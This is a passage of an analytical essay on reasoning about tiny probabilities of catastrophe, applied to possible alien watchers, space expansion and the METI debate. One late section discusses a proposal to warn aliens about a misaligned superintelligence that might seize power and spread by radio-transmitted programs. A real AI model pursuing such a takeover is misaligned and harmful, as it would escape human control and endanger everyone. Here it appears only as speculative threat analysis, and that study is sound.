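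An argument can be a Pascal's mugging without appealing to magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), the mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint of beer. He appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday action could change it. The same reasoning could support buying anyone anything. A rule against launching self-replicating probes is much more closely connected to the danger it is supposed to prevent than buying a pint is to the long-term future.

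The best test of the argument is whether it weakens as the probability falls. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a chance of 1 to 50 in a million means an expected loss of 8,000 to 400,000 lives. If those figures were well founded, a government could reasonably pay for a precaution, as it might against an asteroid with the same chance of hitting Earth. If better evidence made the probability a thousand times lower, the expected loss would fall to 8 to 400 lives, and the precaution would be worth a thousandth as much. Someone who still wanted to spend as much because the future might hold a thousand times more people, or the punishment might be a thousand times worse, would be reasoning as the mugger wants Pascal to.

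## How far can poorly grounded estimates be trusted?

An astronomer who has tracked an asteroid might give it a one in 100,000 chance of hitting Earth, and a philosopher might get the same chance of an attack by watchers by multiplying three guesses. A second astronomer repeating the calculation would get nearly the same figure, but a second philosopher could easily get one a thousand times higher or lower. On expected value, the two dangers matter equally if the losses are equal. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that we should hesitate more before acting on reasoning we are unsure of, even after adjusting the probability for our doubts.

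### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety study that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the study's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, and let P(X|A) mean the probability of X given A. The full probability is then

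P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

Flaws are common enough to justify such numbers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model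 left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but it also examines an older American collider that some people feared might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put that risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far more than the risk the analysis reported.

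Five years after the American collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however few planets do. The same problem makes it less reassuring that watchers have so far left humanity alone. If they destroyed nine in ten young civilizations, the remaining one would still have no record of an attack.

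### Why nobody can claim one in a trillion

Suppose someone argues that life is so rare that an attack which restraint would avert has a one in a trillion chance. Let us grant this argument a 99.9% chance of being sound, which is generous for a claim about the origin of life. If it fails, we are left with whatever we would have believed without it, say one in a million, the low end of the illustrative range for watchers. The overall chance is then

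0.999 × 10⁻¹² + 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. To get back to about one in a trillion, the person would have to show that an attack had no more than a one in a billion chance even if the argument was wrong, and that takes a second argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* makes the same complaint about a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would make a dangerous black hole. As *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out, a mistake in a figure that low is much more likely than the disaster it describes.

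None of this makes the danger from watchers large. P(X) is a weighted average of the probability if the argument is sound and the probability if it isn't, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The table holds the one-in-a-trillion claim and the 0.1% chance of a flaw fixed, and varies only the probability we would assign to X if the argument failed.

| Chance of an attack if the argument fails | Overall chance of an attack |
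|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |
| zero | 1 in a trillion |

Justifying the top row requires a reason to think that the chance of an attack would be 1% if life turned out to be common. The possibility of a flaw isn't such a reason, because it only means that we have to rely on the other evidence, and there is very little evidence about watchers.

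Ord and colleagues say that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, is usually the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they thought it would be too bold to set it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. That may be fair for a machine built to explore conditions that physicists did not fully understand, but the same reasoning could make any act look dangerous. To the objection that nobody can prove it safe to drop a pencil, Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance. With watching civilizations, there are mechanisms for harm on both sides, since expansion might provoke a punisher and delay might help a rival. The two risks may not be equal, but the failure of an argument for an empty Galaxy doesn't show which is greater.

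Several independent arguments can justify a much lower probability estimate than one argument can. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The analysis argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments against watchers are less independent, because the argument from the silent sky and the model of grabby civilizations would both fail if a civilization were hiding.

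The range of 1 to 50 in a million also comes from a fallible argument, and allowing for mistakes in it could lower or raise the estimate. Suppose the reasoning behind the low end has an even chance of being worthless. If the true figure would then be one in a billion, the overall estimate falls from one in a million to about half that. If it would be one in 1,000, the overall estimate rises to about one in 2,000. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can move ordinary probabilities in either direction. Doubt reliably raises an estimate only when the estimate is so low that almost any alternative would be higher.

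### Shrinking large estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worried about rough calculations that make an action look enormously valuable. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he illustrates the problem with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, because three reviews are weak evidence. One beer-rating site therefore gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

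Karnofsky proposes treating estimates of good done in the same way. Let *m* be the value we would expect before seeing the estimate, σ the standard deviation of our beliefs about that value, *x* the new estimate and τ the standard deviation of its error. If both distributions are normal, meaning that they follow the familiar bell curve, Bayes' theorem gives

corrected estimate = (*m* ÷ σ² + *x* ÷ τ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ² + 1 ÷ τ²)

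The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, weighted by their *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 9.9 when the standard deviation of its error is 0.1, to 5 when it is 1, and to about 0.1 when it is 10.

In the example where each of the first four premises has a one-in-ten chance, the precaution against retaliation by watchers has an expected benefit of 80,000 lives. Suppose the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 80,000, and experience suggests that speculative precautions save 0 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The corrected benefit is then 80,000 ÷ (1 + 800²), or about an eighth of a life. In the version with an expected benefit of 8 lives and an error with a standard deviation of 8, the benefit falls only to 7.95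 lives. On this method, the larger estimate therefore gives much less reason to act.

GiveWell welcomes that result because, if the error grows in step with the estimate, a mugger who threatens more people becomes less persuasive, and Pascal can refuse to pay. Karnofsky thinks cruder discounts fail here, because a person who is 99.99% sure the mugger's claim is worthless still gives it a ten-thousandth of its stated value, however large that value is.

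### How much depends on the prior

The correction is reliable only if the prior is. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord objected that a normal distribution is wrong for the mugger case, and so is a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Both have tails that are too thin. If the value of a precaution follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 lives, the chance that it would save 80,000 is one in a number with about 139,000 digits. The eradication of smallpox has saved many millions of lives, so experience doesn't support a prior that makes saving 80,000 practically impossible.

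If we replace this prior with a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 100 lives, and keep everything else the same, the corrected benefit is about 95 lives. That is still a tiny fraction of 80,000, but about 760 times what the normal prior gives. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about how often extreme benefits occur, not from evidence about watchers.

The width of the prior matters too. David Barry, another commenter, started from an estimate that a charity treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, could save a life for $100. He assumed this put it in the best 5% of such charities. The typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life if the costs of the middle 95% span a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they span a factor of ten.

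Karnofsky admits that he cannot formally justify a prior even for charities, because people can disagree about which past cases to compare a new one with. He prefers to rely on an intuition that draws on many kinds of experience. One could compare a precaution against retaliation by watchers with past fears of alien attack, none of which came true, or with past measures against global disasters, some of which were extremely valuable. Nobody has any experience of dealing with alien civilizations that could inform an intuition.

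Karnofsky and Ord agree on more than their exchange suggests. Ord's formula raises very low probabilities and Karnofsky's lowers very high benefits, but both replace an extreme estimate with a compromise between it and what we would otherwise believe. We already have fairly definite background beliefs about asteroids, but for watching civilizations we have to decide what the background belief should be, and that decision affects the result more than the arithmetic does.

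### The optimizer's curse

Rough estimates also cause trouble when people choose the option with the highest one. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that people who do this should expect the option to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

If three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With a hundred such options, it will average 2.5.

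Retaliation by watchers is one of many speculative dangers, and it gets attention largely because the possible loss is so big. If someone compares a hundred such dangers and worries most about the one with the highest expected loss, that estimate is probably too high. If all hundred are equally serious and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the one that looks worst will usually seem about 300 times as serious as it is. This can happen even when nobody writes the estimates down. Coverage Critic (2019), a blog on charities, points out that informal comparisons also combine uncertainty and possible bias with something like optimization.

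The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, since errors then seldom change which option comes top, so it is no reason to ignore a danger that really is much larger than the others. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments like Karnofsky's, which they call "disciplined skepticism", but these also need a prior. Their own paper contained an error that survived careful checking. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected its figures for expected disappointment, which were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation, although their general conclusions still held.

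### Tarsney's challenge

Even an accurate estimate of what a precaution achieves today may be little help in predicting what it will achieve in a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether our ability to predict the effects of our actions shrinks faster than the importance of the future grows.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on dangers such as engineered pandemics would, by his deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. The benefit of that research lasts until what he calls an *exogenous nullifying event*, after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. A later catastrophe could be such an event, because humanity would be gone either way. Another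 could be the arrival of a civilization that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out.

If nullifying events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*), and Tarsney multiplies the value of each future year by that chance. In his first model, humanity spreads to other stars and the value it creates grows roughly with the cube of time. The research is the better use of the money in this model if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. In his second model, humanity stays in the Solar System, and *r* has to be below 0.000000012, or about one event in 83 million years.

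Permanent restraint would put humanity in the second model, where far fewer attempts to improve the distant future are worthwhile. A ban on launching probes would also have to last, because the danger from watchers would return if it collapsed. If the ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for 1,000 years.

Other civilizations also make *r* harder to estimate. Tarsney notes that plausible figures for how often they arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He therefore assigns probabilities to several values instead of looking for a single best one. If we give one chance in 1,000 to the expansion model and, within it, one chance in 1,000 to a rate of at most one nullifying event per million years, the research is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But this result makes Tarsney uneasy, because nearly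 all of that value comes from a combination with a one in a million chance of being true.

If we average over models, the one with the largest stakes can therefore determine the result even if hardly anyone believes it. A modeller can then change the result again by adding a model with even more extravagant stakes.

### Choosing without an average

People who refuse to use such estimates must still choose what to do, and doing nothing is an option with its own risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, observes that people who manage risks must often work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

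Several decision rules let us choose without assigning each model a single probability. The table applies three of them to humanity's choice between expanding soon, delaying and never expanding. Its values are invented, on a scale from 0 (the loss of everything) to 100 (the best future).

If there are no watchers, humanity loses almost nothing by delaying expansion and half of the possible value by never expanding. If there are watchers who punish expansion, expanding soon destroys humanity. A delay gives humanity a 60% chance of discovering them in time and staying home, where its future is worth 50. If there are rivals, humanity keeps most of what it wants by expanding soon and loses most of it by waiting. Bold type marks the option that each rule selects.

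| Option | No watchers | Watchers punish expansion | Rivals exploit delay | Worst value | Largest regret | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand soon | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | **50** | **99.88** |
| Delay | 99.99 | 30 | 20 | **20** | 60 | 99.84 |
| Never expand | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 49.96 |

*Maximin* selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is delay. It ignores probability, so it would still select delay if punishers and rivals each had one chance in a trillion of existing. Its choice also depends heavily on which models are included. If we add a patron who destroys any civilization that fails to expand promptly, all three options have a worst value of zero and maximin ranks them equally. If instead we assume that rivals leave inhabited planets alone, so that never expanding is worth 25 in their presence, maximin switches to never expanding.

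*Minimax regret* selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what humanity gets and the best it could have done if it had known which model was true. Expanding soon has a maximum regret of 50, which occurs if there are punishers, when humanity gets 0 and could have had 50. Delay has a maximum regret of 60, which occurs if there are rivals, when humanity gets 20 and could have had 80. The rule therefore selects expanding soon. But if a future at home were worth 65 instead of 50, the maximum regret from expanding soon would rise to 65 and the rule would select delay. Making permanent restraint more attractive would thus change the choice between the other two options, although the rule rejects permanent restraint in both cases.

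The last column uses *maximin expected utility*, also called Γ-maximin. Given a set of credences, this rule finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and selects the option whose lowest value is highest. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, classes it, along with maximin and minimax regret, as a conservative rule that prioritizes avoiding bad outcomes.

Suppose our credences in punishers and in rivals each lie between 0 and 1 in 1,000, and we judge each option by its lowest expected value across those ranges. Every option has its lowest value when both credences are at the top of the range, and expanding soon comes out slightly ahead of delay. If the range for punishers extends to 3 in 1,000, delay wins by 99.70 to 99.68. Unlike maximin, this rule uses probabilities, but the choice depends on the outer edge of the range, where our estimates are least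 reliable.

The more permissive maximality rule would allow both expanding soon and delaying, since each is better on some of these credences. It would exclude permanent restraint, because delaying is better on every credence in the set. With these values, permanent restraint can have the highest expected value only if our credence in punishers is above 55%, whatever we believe about rivals, and the evidence doesn't support a credence near that. Different values could change the threshold, but as long as permanent restraint sacrifices a large part of the future, only a high credence in punishers or a rule that ignores credences will favour it.

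### The precautionary principle

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This idea, the *precautionary principle*, might seem well suited to the risk of retaliation by watching civilizations, since the possible harm is irreversible and certainty is unattainable.

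It is hard to say what the precautionary principle requires. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics raise. The weak version says only that we may take precautions before we are certain, which no reasonable person would dispute. The strong version says that we must prevent every possible serious harm, which is contradictory because precautions can cause serious harm too. In the case of watching civilizations, the strong version forbids expansion because watchers might punish it, but also forbids restraint because of the danger from rivals.

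Some defenders would apply the precautionary principle only to dangers that reach a minimum level of evidence. Steel answers that the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution reaches the same level. Hopster, writing about climate uncertainty, says that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a fantasy. Watchers are more than a fantasy, since physics permits them and several writers have given reasons to expect them, and the same is true of rivals.

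The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by restricting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which Steel summarizes:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative to the precaution might lead to catastrophe.

Restraint in space meets the conditions on this list poorly. Delaying expansion sacrifices little, but it might not prevent an attack and leaves an opening for rivals. Never expanding would satisfy a punisher, but it would sacrifice a great deal and wouldn't protect humanity from rivals either. The condition about probabilities is only partly met, since astronomers know something about how many civilizations there could be.

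Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy for us to learn much from it. For example, if we remove the rivals from the table and assume that a delay is certain to reveal any punishers, delay is worth 99.99 without watchers and 50 with them. Maximin, minimax regret and Γ-maximin then all rank delay above expanding soon, as does expected value if the chance of punishers is above one in 5,000. Agreement in such a simple case doesn't show which rule to follow once the rivals are put back. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution, and it draws its examples from navigation practices.

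Some precise versions of the principle fail even under severe uncertainty. Stewart examines one that rules out an act if it is more likely than its alternative to cause a catastrophe, but rules out neither if both are equally likely to cause one. He proves that this version conflicts with the plausible idea that, other things equal, making a bad outcome less likely makes an act better.

Suppose two plans for launching probes are equally likely to provoke watchers, but one is less likely to fail for ordinary engineering reasons. The principle permits either, although the more reliable plan is obviously better. A defender could drop the part about equally likely catastrophes, but Stewart proves a similar result for a version without it. The remaining part is also hard to accept, because it would rule out an act that raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, whatever the benefits.

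Steel's own version of the principle is more useful here. He first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Anyone applying the principle must then specify how much evidence is enough, how serious the harm must be and what precaution to take. Finally, the precaution must be *proportional*, which for Steel means both consistent and efficient. It is *consistent* if the same version of the principle does not also recommend against it, and *efficient* if no other consistent precaution is less burdensome.

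Suppose the principle applies to any risk of human extinction of at least one in a million. On the illustrative figures, the chance of punishment that restraint would avert is 1 to 50 in a million, so the principle applies to it. On the assumptions used earlier for Naudé's timescale, the chance that a rival arrives during a 50-year delay is only 1 in 10 million, so this version of the principle permits the delay. It doesn't permit permanent restraint, because on the same assumptions the rival is certain to arrive eventually and would find humanity undefended.

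A short delay therefore passes Steel's tests, at least with a threshold of one in a million. At one in 10,000, the principle would not rule out expansion, and at one in 100 million it would rule out the delay as well. We have no better reason for choosing one in a million than a maximin reasoner has for choosing a list of models. Efficiency more firmly favors searching for watchers with telescopes over postponing a launch, because a search would cost less and would improve the estimates on which all these rules depend.

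## What does the dispute over sending messages into space show?

For half a century, astronomers have argued about *METI* (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), the practice of deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. METI is a smaller act than launching self-replicating probes, but both might attract the attention of aliens. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to launch such probes, and METI is the only practice over which people have had to decide how much a speculative danger from aliens should count.

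### Messages and warnings

In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a brief message to M13, a star cluster about 29,000 light years away. Gertz (2016) writes in *Reviewing METI* that Drake only wanted to show that it could be done, and later regretted sending the message. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the same beam would have been a million times stronger at a star 29 light years away than at M13.

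Martin Ryle, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, responded by asking the International Astronomical Union to denounce sending messages to the stars, according to Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI*. People kept sending them. Zapp (2023), in *Speaking Out to Outer Space*, examines 14 messages from 1962 to 2018 and finds that authorship shifted away from the political and scientific elites behind the early ones. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes a message that only two people wrote and perhaps 20 helped to send, and predicts that falling costs will lead to more messages.

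The best-known warnings compare humanity with peoples overrun by stronger societies. Jared Diamond made this comparison in 1999, pointing out that stone-age societies have often collapsed after contact with technological ones. According to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (Billingham and Benford, 2011), Stephen Hawking feared that an older civilization might have powers beyond our understanding and follow policies we know nothing about.

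Conquerors on Earth arrived in person, with weapons and diseases, so these cases are a poor guide to contact by radio. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, suggest that if travel between stars is too difficult or takes too many resources, aliens would gain little from harming a civilization they could only exchange messages with. Gertz replies that they wouldn't need to come themselves, since a small projectile moving at a large fraction of the speed of light could do enormous damage.

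The writer David Brin asks for less than Ryle did, arguing in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* for "conversation, patience and due diligence" before anyone transmits. The question became more pressing when Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak asked the SETI Institute, which searches for alien signals, to start sending powerful signals to nearby stars. Its board refused, and Vakoch founded METI International to send them instead.

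In February 2015, members of the SETI programme at Berkeley drafted a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message. The signers included Brin, Elon Musk and the physicist Paul Davies. Two years later, METI International and a Catalan institute sent prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star, which has a potentially habitable planet. *Whispering At The Stars* (Benford, 2017) says the star is 12.4 light years away, so a reply could arrive around 2042 at the earliest.

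### Gertz against Vakoch

Gertz calls METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical", but he doesn't claim that a disaster is likely. He says we know only that the probability of a bad outcome lies between zero and one hundred percent. His case depends more on the arguments that a signal can't be recalled, so it commits later generations as well as the senders' own, and that the senders don't ask anyone first.

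He also complains that the senders don't plan to listen for an answer. A message to a star 29 light years away could bring a reply after 58 years, and several radio telescopes around the world would have to watch that star for years to catch it. Senders who don't arrange this accept whatever danger there is and may miss the benefit. Gertz wants agencies, legislatures or treaties to regulate METI, and he wants humanity to listen for decades or centuries first. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports that he has also called on governments to prohibit deliberately sending other stars signals stronger than a television broadcast.

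Vakoch published "In defence of METI" in *Nature Physics* in 2016 and told Inside Outer Space that sending powerful, intentional signals was one of his organization's top priorities. He regards METI as an experiment to test whether a deliberate signal will bring a reply. But silence would be hard to interpret, because there might be nobody at the target star, or somebody who wasn't listening or chose not to answer.

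Vakoch's better argument, which Brin quotes in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014), is that humanity should send as well as listen because an older civilization would be better at deciphering a younger one's message than the other way round. Brin thinks the argument fails, but calls it perhaps the first cogent one for METI. Zaitsev adds in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that if every civilization only listens, no search for signals can succeed. Gertz replies that older civilizations may have good reasons for their silence, and that the youngest should not go first.

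### Is Earth already detectable?

METI's defenders often say that any aliens able to harm humanity must already know about it from Earth's radio leakage, city lights or atmosphere. That depends on the signal and on how good the aliens' telescopes are. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculate how far away humanity could detect its own signals with the best radio telescopes it has or will soon have. Haqq-Misra and colleagues instead assume a receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre.

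| Signal from Earth | Reach in light years | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| Radar beam used to study planets and asteroids | 12,000 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Leakage from mobile-phone networks | 4 | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Radar beam from Arecibo | 200,000 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Steady carrier wave of one television station | 50 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
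| Messages of the Lone Signal project | 1.5 | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, too far for a civilization there with humanity's telescopes to pick up Earth's mobile-phone leakage. The radar beam can be detected 3,000 times as far away as the leakage can. But the beam is very narrow, and astronomers point it at asteroids and planets, which seldom have a nearby star directly behind them. Gertz suggests muting the radar when one does. A METI sender, by contrast, deliberately aims the same kind of beam at a star.

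These reaches are the greatest distances at which a receiver could detect the signals, not how far the signals have travelled. The Arecibo message has travelled only about 52 light years, so the absence of bad consequences so far is hardly evidence that METI is safe.

Earth's atmosphere has been observable for much longer. Oxygen became plentiful in it about 2.4 billion years ago, and a distant astronomer who detected that oxygen could infer that the planet might have life, but not that it had technology. Industrial pollution would be better evidence of technology, but present or planned telescopes could detect it only at close range. Sheikh and colleagues find that the radar beam is detectable from at least about 1,000 times farther away than any sign of technology other than radio.

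Much larger instruments could do better. Aliens might use their own star's gravity as a lens, for instance, but Gertz points out that each such telescope would see Earth only briefly, once in a 13,000-year orbit. He estimates that aliens would need many millions of them to find our leakage reliably.

The claim that Earth is already detectable is therefore weak if the watchers are a distant civilization with telescopes like ours, but strong if they have machines in the Solar System. Nearby watchers don't need a message to find humanity, so a message could affect them only by showing that humanity wants to talk.

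Some defenders of METI hope a message will change how watching aliens treat us. On one version of the zoo hypothesis, aliens will leave humanity alone until it asks to join them. This answers Gertz's objection that a message would be pointless if aliens had already seen our television. But it weakens the assurance that aliens who meant harm would have done it by now, because watchers who are waiting for a signal might respond with a welcome or an attack.

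The argument is even weaker as a reason not to worry about expansion. A watcher that has known about humanity for thousands of years would learn little from a radio greeting, but self-replicating probes might still alarm it.

### Attempts to score or settle the risk

In 2005 the Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár proposed the San Marino Scale, which rates transmissions from 1 to 10 by adding two numbers. The first, from 0 to 5, compares the signal's strength with the Sun's radio output at the same frequency, and each point means a tenfold increase. The second, from 1 to 5, depends on the kind of transmission. A radar beam with no message gets 1, and a reply to aliens who don't yet know about humanity gets 5.

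A radar beam 100,000 times as strong as the Sun's output would thus score 6, and a reply no stronger than the Sun's output would score 5. The scale is useful for comparing how conspicuous transmissions are. It does not account for the chance that anyone is listening or what they would do, so even a transmission that scored 10 would be harmless if the Galaxy were empty.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues include those unknowns. In their framework, the value of METI is

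*p* × *M* + *B* − *C*

where *p* is the chance that aliens detect the signal, *M* is the expected value to humanity of what they then do, *B* is the value of side benefits such as education, and *C* is the cost. Humanity can raise or lower *p* by sending stronger or weaker signals, but nobody knows whether *M* is positive or negative.

They conclude that weak transmissions may continue, because these add almost nothing to *p*, and that nobody can yet say whether powerful ones are worthwhile. The Lone Signal project, which was sending its own messages, paid for the research and asked for its transmitter to be included. The favourable verdict on that transmitter is still credible, because its messages could be detected only about a third of the way to the nearest star and so carried practically no danger and no prospect of a reply.

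*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) goes further, claiming to prove that the sign of *M* is undecidable before humanity detects aliens. The argument uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that halts once it has determined whether contact would be good or bad, and infers that no program can determine this.

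Haqq-Misra's proof doesn't work. Turing's result is about an infinite family of questions, some of which are easy. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though we don't know which is right about aliens. To prove undecidability, Haqq-Misra would have to show that a method for answering questions about contact could solve the halting problem, but he argues in the other direction.

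His practical point still holds without the proof. A moratorium that lasts until people know whether contact is safe may last until they find aliens, which may never happen. He describes three policies: assume contact would be harmful and don't send, assume it would be beneficial and send, or assume it would make no difference and let anyone send at their own expense. Under the third policy, senders would stop as soon as humanity detected aliens, but they could not call back messages already on their way. That policy also sets *M* to exactly zero, which is as much of a guess as the other two assumptions.

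Learning can also be partial. If a thorough search of nearby stars found no technology, it would lower *p* for those stars without providing any information about *M*, and it would make a signal to them less worrying and less worth sending. A moratorium with a fixed end could allow time for such a search.

### What binds a sender?

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted its first principles for responding to an alien signal in 1989. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) call them a voluntary framework in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*. The Academy revised the principles in 2010 and again this year, after a long consultation in which the drafters tried both stricter and looser wording for the clause on replies.

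The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) asks scientists not to reply to a confirmed detection until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and similar bodies. The procedure for those consultations doesn't exist yet, and the Academy leaves it to a separate agreement. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* (2026) reported that no institution, government or individual gets to reply without consultation, but this overstates the principle, which is voluntary and addressed to scientists.

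In a footnote to the new declaration, the Academy calls METI before a detection a "separate and distinct subject" that the declaration does not address. Gertz had argued that an earlier version of the reply rule forbade METI, since what applies after a detection must surely apply before one. Oddly, under the new declaration scientists should consult the world before answering aliens who have made themselves known, but the Academy asks nothing of someone who signals to aliens nobody has found.

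Vakoch has used the weakness of the rules in his own defence. In remarks collected by Cowing (2017) in *SETI vs METI Dispute*, he said that everyone who searches for aliens is already endorsing transmissions to them, because nobody could stop people from replying once a search succeeded. If he is right, a ban on METI would only delay humanity's first message. The delay would still have some value, because people sending a reply would at least know that the other civilization existed and what it had chosen to send.

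### Warning aliens about AI

Effective altruists have recently debated a proposal to send a message warning aliens that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence, and advising them never to run code or build anything from instructions sent from Earth. The concern is that such an AI might spread fastest by radio, sending programs that would take over any civilization that ran them.

Supporters of the proposal expect it to make other civilizations safer, and they think watchers might treat humanity better for having warned them. They also argue that a misaligned AI would have less to gain from seizing power if its potential victims were on their guard. The message could even include a promise that aliens will treat an AI well if it has treated its makers well, which would give the AI a selfish reason to spare humanity.

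Critics objected that aliens are far away in unknown directions, that reaching them would take too much energy, and that any civilization close enough to matter would already know about Earth. One critic added that the money could save a life in sub-Saharan Africa. A supporter replied that the real audience was the AI. The supporter compared this to a person under attack who shouts out of an open window without knowing whether police are outside, because the attacker doesn't know either.

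The energy objection isn't decisive. The supporters suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Scaling up the figures of Haqq-Misra and colleagues implies that a receiver there would need an area of about 160 square kilometres to pick up a very slow signal from a radar like Arecibo's. An advanced civilization could presumably build a receiver that large. The signal could carry about one bit every ten seconds, so a 1,000-character warning would take almost a day to send.

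The choice of Andromeda is harder to justify. Supporters say that distant aliens would gain most because they would have longer between the warning and the AI's arrival, which is true if the AI travels by ship. But a radio signal from the AI would travel as fast as the warning. If people sent the warning ten years before the AI took over, aliens at any distance would have about ten years to prepare for the signal.

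The comparison with an open window also fails if the AI can work out for itself whether watchers are likely to be nearby. If it believed they were, it would already be cautious. Otherwise, it would have little to fear from a message that takes millions of years to arrive.

The proposal might even increase the risk of retaliation. Its supporters argue that any aliens able to harm humanity already know that Earth has life. But the warning would also tell them that humanity is close to building a dangerous expander and may be unable to stop it. That would give a watcher inclined to strike first a strong reason to do so. A watcher that valued honesty might offer help instead, and nobody knows which response is more likely.

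### From messages to probes

Neither a message nor a self-replicating probe can be taken back once it is far enough away, but the loss from holding back differs greatly between the two. If METI International had waited 50 years before signalling to Luyten's Star, the earliest possible reply would have moved from about 2042 to about 2092. People would have lost a small chance of learning something sooner, and they could have changed their minds at any time.

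*Reworking the SETI Paradox* reports Zaitsev's argument that a civilization that doesn't reach out may die of apathy and isolation. Aliens might also know how to survive dangers that humanity hasn't met yet. But these benefits are as speculative as the harms, and humanity could get some of them by listening alone.

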